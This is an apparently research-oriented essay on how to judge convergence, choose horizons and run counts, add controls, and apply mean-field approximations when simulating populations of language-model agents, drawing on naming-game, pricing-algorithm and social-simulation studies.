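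The 98 percent threshold also means different things at different population sizes. In a population of N agents, one holdout that always uses the other word takes part in 2/N of all interactions and makes each of them fail. With 24 agents, 8.3 percent of interactions fail, so the group should miss the threshold. With more than 100 agents, a single holdout causes less than 2 percent of interactions to fail. In a population of 10,000, about a hundred holdouts could remain in a run that counts as a consensus.

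A small group can pass the rule by luck. With 24 agents, the window holds 72 interactions, and at most one of them may fail. A group with one permanent holdout has a 1.4 percent chance of passing in any given window. A run of 1,000 rounds contains 333 non-overlapping windows, and the chance that at least one of them passes is 99 percent. Real agents remember and adapt, so few would hold out permanently, but the problem applies to any rule that a run has to satisfy only once. A simple remedy is to let the run continue for a fixed time after it passes and report whether it still does.

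A run that fails such a rule may still have settled. With two of the word pairs, large populations of agents built on the Llama model often failed to agree on a word. In these cases, the study's equations for very large populations show lasting mixtures of both words. The study's criterion tests for consensus, so even a steady mixture would fail it.

Economists who study pricing algorithms use a different kind of rule. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation, and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. A run counts as converged when no program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Otherwise it ends after a billion periods. Because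 the rule is based on strategies rather than prices, it can count a run as converged when the market has settled into a regular price cycle, even though the price curve never flattens.

However, the programs also try random prices, though less and less often. If this exploration decays at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per period, a program tries a random price in 37 percent of periods after 100,000 periods and in 0.0045 percent after a million. Over the next 100,000 periods, it would try about three random prices, while its table in the two-firm version covers 225 situations. So a strategy can stay unchanged simply because the program has almost stopped trying alternatives.

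Strategies that have stopped changing may also not form a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues checked for one separately and found it in some runs but not others. Researchers have since debated what the high prices in these simulations mean. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated traders of a storable good and showed that seemingly collusive prices may result from too little exploration. If they are right, the line on a convergence plot goes flat partly because the algorithms have stopped learning.

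### How long to wait

A study's horizon is the longest time it allows a run to last. In the standard naming game, which uses simple programmed agents rather than language models, the number of interactions needed for consensus grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. A group a hundred times as large therefore needs a thousand times as many interactions, or ten times as many rounds. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses this scaling as a benchmark for its own agents.

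Suppose ten agents typically agree after 10 rounds. By this rule, a thousand agents need about 100 rounds and a hundred thousand need about 1,000. A study that stops every run after 50 rounds would find consensus in the first group but not in the other two, though all three would eventually reach the same consensus. The team-forming experiment of Guo and colleagues had a 30-round limit, so any groups that failed to converge in it may also have needed more time.

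A short horizon can also make a system look settled when it is not. If the distance to the equilibrium halves every 1,000 rounds, it shrinks by only 7 percent over the last 100 rounds. Ordinary random fluctuations would hide a change that small on a graph.

### Tests for a steady state

Statisticians call a series stationary if its average, spread and other statistical properties stay the same over time. Stationarity is a more useful standard than flatness when agents make random choices, because their behaviour keeps fluctuating even in a steady state.

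Grazzini (2012), in *Analysis of the Emergent Properties*, adapted a simple test to agent-based models. The researcher discards the early part of the run, cuts the rest into windows, and notes whether each window's average is above or below the overall level. In a steady series, the highs and lows come in random order. With ten of each, one expects about 11 streaks, give or take two. A series that drifts slowly upward might have ten lows followed by ten highs, and only two streaks would almost never happen by chance. The windows have to be long enough that what happens in one has little effect on the next. Otherwise, neighbouring windows will resemble each other even in a steady state.

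A run that passes this test looks steady, but it could do so at any of several equilibria. Grazzini therefore treats ergodicity as a separate question. A system is ergodic if one long run shows all the behaviour that many separate runs would show. The system of seven date-writers is not ergodic. Each run is steady after one round, but half of the runs end with the day first and half with the month first, so a single run would show only one of these outcomes, however long it lasted.

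The usual check for convergence is to start several runs from widely scattered states and compare them. In *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, Gelman and Rubin (1992) proposed a measure for this, now called R-hat. For long runs it is close to √(1 + B/W), where W is the average variance within a run and B is the variance between the runs' averages. If all runs fluctuate around the same level, B is small and R-hat is near 1. Suppose two runs stay near +0.9 and two near −0.9, each with a variance of 0.01. Then B is 1.08 and R-hat is about 10, well above the common thresholds of 1.01 to 1.1.

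Gelman and Rubin designed the measure for a kind of statistical computation in which all runs should reach the same answer, so a high value means something has gone wrong. In a simulation of agents, a high value may be the main finding, because it shows that the outcome depends on the start. A low value is reassuring only if the starts were widely scattered, since runs that begin in the same basin of attraction agree with each other even if other basins exist. If the agents stop changing, W is zero and the formula divides by zero, but then counting the final states is enough.

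None of these tests can detect a state that lasts very long and then collapses after the simulation has ended.

### How many runs

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1−p)^n. When all n runs succeed, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance equals 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs |
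|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

When the outcomes are mixed, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Guo and colleagues found 73.2 percent stability across 400 runs, which gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 7,500 runs. Researchers should decide in advance what margin their claim requires and calculate the number of runs from that.

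A common alternative is to keep adding runs until the results stop changing much. *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis* (Lee, Filatova and colleagues, 2015) discusses a version that uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This works for quantities that vary moderately from run to run. It can't reliably detect rare disasters, because the estimates may look stable after 20 runs without a collapse.

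*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) covers multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It recommends doing ten independent training runs and reporting the interquartile mean with a confidence interval. The interquartile mean leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the results, which keeps a few lucky runs from deciding which algorithm looks best. But it is a poor measure of stability, because it can leave out the runs that collapsed. If eight of ten runs score 1 and two collapse to 0, the interquartile mean is still 1.

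The runs also have to be independent, and with language models a repetition must be defined carefully. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can respond differently to identical inputs, even within one session. A random seed that fixes the starting state and the order of play may therefore not reproduce the run, so researchers need to keep the transcripts as well. The model itself may also change. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's survey answers from April 2023 differed from those it generated in July.

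### Runs without interaction, and runs with other words

A convergence plot can show a flat line at 98 percent agreement even if the agents never coordinated. Suppose each agent, on its own, prefers the same word and picks it 99 percent of the time. Two such agents that have never exchanged a message pick the same word in 98.02 percent of cases, so they would be expected to meet the naming-game criterion from the first round.

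To rule this out, a study needs a control run in which the agents get the same prompts and make the same number of choices but receive nothing from one another. If the curve levels off at the same height, interaction did not cause the agreement. A better control gives the agents messages recorded in other runs, which keeps the prompts at their usual length and form but prevents the agents from affecting one another. Li and Tao ask for negative controls of this general kind, and for experiments that remove or change one mechanism at a time.

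The naming-game study has a partial control of this kind. It measures each model's preference before any interaction and compares it with the share of groups that ended on each word. It also compares the groups with a mathematical version of the game in which agents start with the same preference but never change it in response to what they remember. The difference between the mathematical version's prediction and the groups' outcome measures how much the models' reactions to their own histories matter.

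Researchers can also test a simulation on a problem with a known answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this for opinion dynamics, using two reference models. In the first, every agent moves to the average opinion of its neighbours. In the second, it averages only over neighbours whose opinions are close enough to its own. Ju and colleagues turned numerical opinions into text and had a language model update the text after reading the neighbours' posts. They then turned the result back into a number and compared it with the reference model's number for the same step.

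With the right prompts, the language model came close to the intended dynamics. But the match depended heavily on the prompt, and even small changes in wording or extra blank spaces affected it. The measure of sensitivity, the difference in average error between two prompts, may understate the problem. If one prompt makes agents move 0.1 too far and another makes them stop 0.1 short, the errors are equal and the measured sensitivity is zero, though the two groups would behave quite differently.

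These results come from models that are at least two years old. The 2026 paper on the microscopic dynamics of naming games cites a study of language-model agents on a grid. In that study, rewording the prompt changed the strength of the effects but left the kind of collective behaviour much the same. Whether wording matters probably depends on how close the system is to a boundary between two kinds of outcome. Researchers can test this sensitivity to wording by repeating some of their runs with paraphrased prompts.

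### What reviews of the field found

Agent-based modelling had these problems long before language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recall that the field faced a replication crisis when researchers found that they could almost never reproduce published models, and that some findings came from software bugs. One response was the ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) protocol, which Grimm, Berger and colleagues published in 2006 in *A standard protocol for describing individual-based and agent-based models*. It sets a fixed order for describing a model, including its purpose, variables, sequence of events, starting state and every rule of behaviour.

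An ODD description is meant to let another researcher rebuild the simulation. With language-model agents it can't do this completely, because the most important rule of behaviour is inside the language model. Larooij and Törnberg conclude from their review that language models may make validation harder. Studies often validate their simulations by whether the behaviour looks plausible, or by outcome measures only loosely connected to the mechanism being tested. Li and Tao find that much of the literature presents a few selected runs and reports little about how much runs differ, so readers can't tell whether another seed would have given a different result.

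Wu and colleagues judged 21 prominent studies somewhat more favorably. Twenty tested whether their results held under other prompts, models or settings, although nine of these did so only partly. Of the 14 that compared their agents with data on people, all checked the average and nine checked the spread, which in most cases was smaller among the agents. The studies were highly cited or came from leading conferences, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

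The largest audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should differ from one another (profile), respond to what others do (interaction) and remember it (memory). The prompt should not dictate the result (minimal control), the model should not recognise the experiment (unawareness), and the study should compare its results with data on people, not just with a theory (realism). According to the audit, 91.1 percent of the studies break at least one requirement, and only 14 studies meet all six.

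Most studies satisfy the first three requirements, but only 46.7 percent satisfy minimal control, 37.7 percent unawareness and 36.1 percent realism. Six current models, shown only the agents' instructions, correctly identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2 percent of cases, compared with 50.8 percent in a pilot with older models. The audit attributes the rise to more capable models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

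The auditors then repeated five published experiments, first as the original researchers ran them and then with the offending features removed.

| Experiment | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies among 3 agents | Gave agents personalities and let them infer relations from conversation | "Balanced" outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
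| A message passed along a chain of 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the majority | Replaced a tally of others' answers with a dialogue | Agents switched answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Hid the number of friends each agent had | No significant difference |

The second experiment is the most informative about method. It started from all 64 possible combinations of friendly and hostile relations, with ten runs from each, so the choice of starting states cannot explain the result. The auditors also added the changes one at a time. Making the agents interact properly had almost no effect by itself. Giving them personalities reduced the share of balanced outcomes by 14 percentage points, and hiding the theory behind the experiment reduced it by 26. The agents had often mentioned that theory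 by name in their reasoning. Much of the apparent group dynamics came from each model's knowledge of social psychology.

The evidence from the other re-runs is less solid. In the fake-news experiment, the 18 results in each condition came from three runs on each of six news items, and runs on the same item are likely to resemble one another. The reported test statistic, 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom, would give a p-value below 0.001, not the 0.011 printed beside it. In the network experiment, the finding held after the changes, but with five runs of 300 agents the test could have missed a considerable difference. The audit names the models used in four of the re-runs, and these are from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generations, so those re-runs are better evidence about the published designs than about how current models behave.

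The audit says that its principles do not cover studies of how a population of AI agents behaves in its own right. A population of identical agents is unrealistic as a model of a town, but it may be an accurate model of a thousand copies of one trading agent. Data on people are also irrelevant to such a population. The requirements about prompts still matter. If the instructions tell agents to reach consensus, a flat line at consensus shows that they followed instructions. If agents recognise a textbook game, they may play the textbook solution and then behave differently in a real market that doesn't look like a game.

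The naming-game study includes some precautions here. Agents are prompted to maximise their own points and are given no strategy. They also see only their own recent interactions and never learn that they belong to a group, according to NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group that includes one of the study's authors.

### The cost of strict standards

Few groups could meet all these standards at once. If each agent acts once per round, 300 runs with 100 agents and 100 rounds take three million model calls. Checking every combination of five settings with four possible values each would multiply that by 1,024, to about three billion. The PIMMUR auditors themselves had to limit the size of their simulation. The original friendship network had 2,500 agents and needed one query for each new arrival. In the auditors' version, each newcomer talks to every existing member, which takes 44,850 conversations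 for 300 agents and over three million for 2,500, so they used 300. If researchers ignored every study without a full set of controls, they would lose many early observations, including surprising ones that are worth following up.

The standard of evidence should depend on the claim. Wu and colleagues propose this for simulations of people. They argue that validation has to go deeper the more a research question depends on differences between agents, and that researchers should claim less when the evidence is thin. For AI populations, this means that only a claim about what usually or almost never happens needs hundreds of runs. A study can also proceed in stages, since a single failure in the first 20 runs refutes a claim that the group always settles.

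Some of the most useful steps take almost no extra work, such as plotting individual runs, counting every ending and publishing the prompts. Doing many runs can also take little computing if the groups are small or the choices simple, as with Zou's 10,000 communities. In the naming game with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded the model's choice probabilities for each state once, and could then simulate as many runs as they liked without calling the model again.

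Li and Tao argue that leaving out explicit rules for scheduling, visibility and incentives does not remove the assumptions, but hides them in the prompts and the software, where nobody can examine them. They are answering a related worry that such rules would turn flexible agents into decoration on a conventional rule-based model. In the date-writing example, someone has to choose whether the agents write together or take turns, and that choice changes the failure rate from 27 to 6 percent even if the paper never mentions it.

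For long tasks with the most expensive models, 300 runs may still be impractical. Researchers can then report the results they have, for example "no failures in 20 runs, so the failure rate may be as high as 14 percent". This claim is weaker than "the system converges", but others can build on it.

### A checklist for one population size

1. State whether the claim is that an outcome can happen or that it usually happens, and give the number of agents it refers to.
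2. Describe the agents and the rules: the exact model and the dates of use, the full prompts, the memory, who reads whom, and the order in which agents act.
3. Say how you chose the starting states, and include some that are far from the expected equilibrium.
4. Plot a quantity that can tell the possible equilibria apart, and show how many agents are still changing their behaviour.
5. Measure time in rounds per agent. Give the stopping rule and the horizon, and continue some runs well beyond the point where they pass.
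6. Report the number of independent runs and every ending, including the runs that never settled, with a confidence interval or an upper limit on the failure rate.
7. Show individual runs, and average only over runs that ended in the same state.
8. Test the last part of the runs for drift, and compare runs from scattered starts.
9. Repeat some runs without interaction and some with reworded prompts. Check whether the model can guess the purpose of the experiment from its instructions.
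10. Publish the code and the transcripts.

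## When a large population follows a simple average equation

We can sometimes draw conclusions about a large population without running a large experiment. When many agents make partly random choices, the randomness tends to average out, and the share of the population choosing each option can come to follow a deterministic equation that does not depend on the population size, N. This equation is called the mean-field limit. If a system has one, we can learn something about every sufficiently large population by proving a stability lemma about the equation. We still need to find out how large the population must be and which systems have such a limit.

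### From one agent's choice to an equation

Suppose N agents each use option A or option B, and x is the share using A. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees x and chooses again, picking A with probability r(x). The share rises by 1/N if the agent switches from B to A, which happens with probability (1−x)r(x). It falls by 1/N if the agent switches from A to B, which happens with probability x(1−r(x)). The expected change in x per step is therefore [r(x) − x]/N.

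If N steps count as one round, each agent chooses once per round on average, whatever the size of the group. The expected change per round is then roughly r(x) − x, which gives the mean-field equation

dx/dt = r(x) − x.

The average equation's equilibria are the shares x at which r(x) = x, and an equilibrium is locally stable if the slope of r there is below 1. Neither condition involves the population size N.

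For example, let r(x) be 0.2 + 0.6x, so that agents lean moderately towards the more common option. The only equilibrium is an even split. A population that starts with 90 percent on A has about 55 percent on A after five rounds, and this forecast is the same for a thousand agents as for a million.

This stability condition assumes that agents choose one at a time. If they all choose at once, the share jumps from x to r(x) in each round, and the slope must also be above −1, or the agents overshoot as the four Cournot firms did.

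*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* has an equation of this form for the naming game, but with one share for each possible memory instead of one for each option. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses such an equation as its starting point for agents on a network.

### How fast the randomness shrinks

If N agents each flip a fair coin to choose between A and B, the share choosing A has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. That is 0.16 for 10 agents, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000, so the fluctuations become ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many agents.

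The share of agents choosing A fluctuates more when agents react to one another than when they flip coins, because a chance surplus of A makes the next agents more likely to pick A. If the response is a straight line with slope s and an equilibrium at one half, the long-run variance of the share is exactly 0.25/[(1−s)N + s], so N agents fluctuate as much as (1−s)N + s independent coin-flippers. A thousand agents are as steady as about 401 coin-flippers when the slope is 0.6, but only about 11 when it is 0.99. Fluctuations still shrink as 1/√N in both cases, but a population with a slope near 1, the edge of stability, has to be much larger before the average equation describes it well. At a slope of exactly 1, the formula gives the variance of a single coin-flipper for any N, because the whole population ends up on one option by chance.

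The same calculation gives the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is s/[(1−s)N + s]. With a slope of 0.6, the correlation is 0.13 for ten agents and 0.0015 for a thousand. Any two agents in a large group therefore behave almost independently, even though every agent influences every other. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence, not the erratic traffic of the routing games. The dissertation *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* traces the concept to Kac's models of gases, in which the agents are colliding molecules.

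### The limit theorem

Kurtz proved in 1970 that a broad class of random processes follows a differential equation over any finite time span. Sandholm showed in 2003 that populations of agents who occasionally revise their choices belong to this class. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) shows that, for any time span T and tolerance ε, if the starting shares approach those of the equation as the population size N grows, the probability that the population strays from the equation's solution by ε or more at any moment up to T goes to zero.

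Kurtz's theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it could in principle require astronomically many agents. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) gives one. With two options, the probability of straying from the average equation by ε is at most 2e^(−cε²N) for some positive constant c, once the number of agents N is large enough. If the exponential factor is 0.1 with 1,000 agents, it is 0.01 with 2,000 and 0.001 with 3,000.

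Kara and Martins use only undergraduate probability to work out an explicit version of the theorem, which gives how large N must be. The required N grows exponentially with the time span. With a tolerance of 0.1, and with the revision rate, the steepness of the equation and its top speed all set to 1, their theorem starts to apply at about 420 million agents for one round and about 3 × 10²⁶ for five. Real populations usually need far fewer. In the example with slope 0.6, a thousand agents have a standard deviation of 0.025, a quarter of that tolerance. The general theorem shows that the equation is the right one to study, but it's a poor guide to how many agents a particular system needs.

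### What the conditions rule out

The equation tracks how many agents use each option, but not which ones. It therefore applies only if the agents are statistically interchangeable and no single agent has more than a tiny influence on the rest. It does not apply to a population in which everyone copies one prominent agent, however large that population is.

For the equation to hold, agents must also influence one another only through the population shares. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested two versions of one update rule with simple programmed agents. When agents sampled opinions from the whole population, they reached consensus at every size tested. When they sampled only from nearby agents on a ring, populations of roughly 30 or more froze into separate blocks, much like the circle of date-writers.

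How agents respond must not change with the population size, N. Benaïm and Weibull exclude agents that work out a best reply in small groups but imitate others in large ones. Sometimes the dependence on N comes from a single factor in the code. In one of Wu and Xiao's programmed societies, each report changed an agent's reputation by an amount divided by N. The effect of reputation on behaviour was −0.43 in small groups and vanished in large ones. Without the division, the effect stayed near −0.45.

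With language models, the wording of the prompt can determine whether this condition holds. Wu and Xiao told agents the population size (40, 200 or 1,000) and how many participants had reported a partner for keeping a donation, then asked whether they would give that partner part of their money. When the prompt gave the reports only as a count, giving changed with the number of reports, and they detected no further effect of population size. When the prompt also gave the percentage, agents from both model families tested responded similarly to equal percentages, even if the counts differed.

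Wu and Xiao report no detected size dependence for the count format. This format is a problem for a mean-field equation, because r(x) has to depend on the share. One report among 40 agents and 25 reports among 1,000 are both 2.5 percent, but an agent that responds to counts treats the second case as much worse. Its response to a given share therefore changes as the population grows. The count result comes from only 24 decisions per combination in the main model, and a strong reaction to percentages in one version of a model was absent in another. Anyone relying on r(x) to depend on the share should therefore test this on the agents in question.

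The response must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the share causes at most a proportionally small change in the response. The date-writers' response is not smooth, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the share passes one half. If 1,001 of them start with random formats and all read one another, the initial share is typically within 0.016 of an even split, yet the group is unanimous after one round. Both formats are equally likely to win, as in the group of seven, and adding agents never makes the outcome predictable.

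The time span has to be finite and chosen before N grows, because at a fixed N a rare run of chance events may eventually move the population away from an equilibrium that is stable in the equation.

Finally, the agents' random errors have to be independent of one another. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) covers models with common noise, meaning random shocks that hit every agent at once, and stresses that these shocks keep a population correlated even in the limit. Suppose shared news makes every coin-flipper choose A with probability 0.6 in half of the rounds and 0.4 in the other half. For ten agents, the standard deviation of the share choosing A is 0.18, close to the 0.16 without the news. For a thousand agents it is 0.10 instead of 0.016, and it never falls below 0.10 however many agents join. A ten-agent simulation would therefore barely show the effect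 of the news, even though that effect causes most of the variation in a large population. A limit equation still exists, but it has to include the shock as a random input, so it predicts a range of outcomes rather than a single path.

Shared shocks are easy to build into a system of language models by accident. In *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents interact only through a running summary of what the population has done, which one language model writes and every agent reads before acting. If the summary stresses one point too much, every agent reads the same slant, and adding agents wouldn't average it out. Mi and colleagues tested their system on real reactions to events on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where it came 47 percent closer to the human distribution than versions without the summary. As Itkin (2026) points out in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, they did not study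 how the system's behaviour depends on the number of agents.

### How small errors accumulate

Even a good average equation is slightly wrong at each step, and the effect of these errors depends on whether later steps shrink or amplify them. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After T steps, the total error is at most ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), or Tε if L is exactly 1. The bounds below use ε = 0.01.

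| Each step multiplies old errors by | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Bound for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | none |

A share can't be wrong by more than 1, so an error bound of 11.6 is useless. The bound first exceeds 1 after 26 steps. Adding agents extends the reliable forecast, but slowly. An error that grows by 10 percent per step doubles about every seven steps, while the one-step error from random sampling halves only when the population quadruples. Forecasting reliably for another seven steps therefore takes four times as many agents.

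A stability lemma is useful here if it concerns the average equation. Close to a stable equilibrium, errors shrink from step to step under a suitable measure of distance, so the finite population stays near the equation's solution for much longer than the general theorem guarantees. Near the boundary between two basins of attraction, however, two populations that start with almost the same share move apart, and sampling error may determine where each ends up.

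### Agents that optimize

So far the agents have followed a fixed response, but in a mean-field game each agent chooses the strategy that is best for it. A strategy is an equilibrium if it is the best choice for a single agent, too small to affect the population shares, given a forecast of how those shares will develop, and if the shares develop as forecast when everyone uses it. Carmona and Laurière contrast this with mean-field control, in which a central planner picks one strategy for the whole population and takes its collective effect into account. A company that runs all the agents would face the planner's problem, while agents with different owners would be playing a game.

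In a real game with N players, each player affects the others a little and the shares fluctuate, so the mean-field strategy is only an approximate equilibrium. The usual measure of the approximation is exploitability, which is how much one player could gain by switching to another strategy while all the others keep using the mean-field strategy.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, bound this gain for games with N players and H steps. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two population states. If L is 1, the gain is at most of order H³/√N, so a game twice as long needs 64 times as many players for the same guarantee. If L is 2, a 20-step game needs about 17 million times as many players as a 10-step game.

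Such a bound might be too cautious, so Yardim and colleagues also construct a game in which the mean-field strategy fails. In the mean-field solution, players start evenly divided between left and right, choose at random, and remain evenly divided. But a small change in how the population is divided strongly affects where players go next. With N players, there is at least a one-in-ten chance of an initial imbalance of 1/√N or more, and the imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. With a million players, it becomes large after roughly nine steps, and a hundred times as many players delays this by only about three steps. Eventually all players gather on the same side in every second round, where the mean-field strategy performs badly.

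In this game, a player's possible gain grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about a million players for 20 steps and a billion for 30. The guarantee can weaken in the same way if the game never ends and players discount the future. Yardim and colleagues prove a minimum error for such a game. With a discount factor of 0.9, halving that minimum takes about 96 times as many players, compared with four times under the 1/√N rule.

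These are worst cases, and Yardim and colleagues identify which games avoid them. If an agent's own situation changes only through its own actions and chance, and the other agents affect only its reward, L is 1 and the exponential requirement disappears. A seller that keeps its own stock and competes only on price comes close to this. Agents that herd, so that a small majority quickly attracts everyone else, are closer to the constructed game. Yardim and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium for an infinite population can be as hard as finding one in an ordinary game with a finite number of players.

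### What each agent perceives

Itkin turns these ideas into a forecast that researchers can make before running a simulation. He replaces each language-model agent with a surrogate agent, a statistical copy of the model's choices that takes little compute to run and is fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers. He then describes the whole population as one average agent that reacts to one average signal. How the error of this description changes with N depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

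| What an agent perceives | Example | Error as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| A signal common to everyone | The inflation rate, or one ranking of posts for a whole site | Falls as 1/√N |
| A signal shared within a community | A feed for people with the same interest | Levels off, and falls only with the number of communities |
| Its neighbours only | News passed on by acquaintances | Depends on the pattern of links, and may grow if agents gain links as N grows |

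With a common signal, all agents react to the same number, and only their individual randomness has to average out. When 20 communities each receive a slightly skewed picture, a million agents amount to only 20 independent draws. An equation with a separate average for each community largely fixes this. Changing the software can move a population from one row of the table to another without changing the agents. For example, OASIS, a social-media simulation for up to a million agents, can show everyone the same ranking of popular posts or give each agent a feed based on its interests. Itkin found that the equation's error practically vanished in the first setting and stayed at a fixed level in the second.

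The last row of the table is harder to summarise because you have to know which agents are linked. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, word of a party reached 13 of them. In Itkin's version, it reached about 11 when each agent had roughly six acquaintances, 7 when each had four and 19 when each had ten. When every informed agent could talk to everybody, the news reached all 25. The average equation corresponds to this last case, so it would have overestimated the spread in Smallville, and counting the agents more carefully would not have corrected the error.

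### The population size at which the error stops falling

Even when all agents receive the same signal, the average equation can have a lasting error if each agent misreads the signal a little. Suppose an agent that sees a signal g spends a fraction g² of its income. The true signal is 0.5, but half the agents see 0.3 and half see 0.7. They spend 9 and 49 percent, an average of 29 percent. Using the average signal in the equation gives 25 percent. The 4-point gap arises because spending is a curved function of the signal, so adding more agents doesn't remove it.

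In a small population, sampling error hides the gap. The agents' spending has a standard deviation of 20 points, so the average over N agents has a sampling error of 20/√N points, which equals the gap when N = 25. Itkin calls this population size N*. It equals the variance of individual responses divided by the square of the gap. The error falls as 1/√N well below N* and is flat well above it. A straight-line response has no gap, so its error keeps falling as N grows.

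Itkin estimated N* for two decisions in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which households decide every month whether to work and how much to spend. He fitted a response curve for each decision to answers from a DeepSeek model. The curve for working levels off strongly, which gives an N* of about 29. Consistent with that estimate, the error stayed flat at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents. The curve for spending is nearly straight, which gives an N* of about 25,000, and the error was still falling at 3,200 agents. Simulations with no more than 3,200 agents would therefore show the spending error falling as 1/√N without revealing that the decline eventually stops.

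Itkin got about 140 for the same set of answers when he read the crossover from the error curve instead of the formula, so the figure of 29 is inexact. Across thirteen sets from models by five companies, N* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000, so it has to be measured for each model. His forecasts for common and community signals were much more reliable and held up in twelve of the thirteen sets.

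Only part of this is proved. Itkin proves that the average equation is correct in expectation, with random errors of order 1/√N, even when the response is curved. The proof assumes that every agent sees exactly the same population average, and that each agent's next action depends on that average, a fixed fraction of its last action and independent noise. His formula for the error with separate communities is exact for straight-line responses, which have no gap. For curved responses, including every case with a finite N*, the formula is an approximation that works best when misreadings are small.

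The wider scheme adds up three errors, which come from who perceives whom, memory and curvature. Itkin calls this a heuristic and does not derive the terms in general. For agents that perceive only their neighbours, the support comes from simulations. He found the role of curvature only after two of his five predictions for the work decision had failed. He had registered those predictions, but he stored them in his repository together with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm that the predictions came first.

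### Predicting many agents from one

When the conditions for a mean-field limit hold, the main evidence about a large population is the measured response of a single agent. Researchers can tell one agent that various shares of the population chose A, record how often it picks A at each share, and solve r(x) = x. The prompts need to match those in the large population, with message lists of the same length and numbers in the same format. A run with ten agents can then check the result. For the response 0.2 + 0.6x, the theory predicts that the share choosing A fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the runs instead cluster near 0 and 1, the agents are reacting to something the equation leaves out.

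Passing this check makes the equation more credible, but it can't reveal problems that appear only at larger sizes, such as a shared shock too small to notice among ten agents. Running the check at two or three sizes is better, provided the larger runs could fail it.

Wu and Xiao divide the problem in a similar way. They calculate how often a social mechanism, such as gossip, reaches a decision in a population of a given size, and separately measure how much it changes the decision when it does. They multiply the two to predict the effect. In a society of language-model agents, the predictions matched the simulated effect exactly at both sizes tested, apart from the final round. With eight agents, gossip led to ten sanctions. With 64, it reached none of 945 decisions. The second match is therefore a weak test of the measured responses, because gossip that reaches no decisions has no effect,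 however agents would have responded to it. But it shows why the result from eight agents would have been a misleading guide to the larger society.

The forecast also depends on measuring the response accurately. If the measured response is too high by a small amount at every share, the predicted equilibrium is too high by that amount divided by 1 − s, where s is the slope. An error of 0.02 moves the equilibrium by 0.05 when the slope is 0.6 and by 0.4 when it is 0.95. Measuring one point of the curve to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,400 answers. The curve may also change over time. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the rate at which agents gave money without any information about their partner rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed.

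## How group size changed outcomes in experiments with language models

A forecast from one agent's responses still has to be compared with what groups do. A few research teams have run the same task with groups of language-model agents of many sizes. Larger groups agreed on a word more predictably in one task, stopped agreeing on an opinion in another, and identified a picture less accurately in a third.

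### From chance to certainty in the naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, whose final version appeared in August 2026, covers the widest range of group sizes. Its experiments use a naming game in which two randomly paired agents each choose a word. Each agent earns 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. The game uses eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", for which language models have shown social bias. All agents in a group are copies of the same model, which is GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B (a Qwen model).

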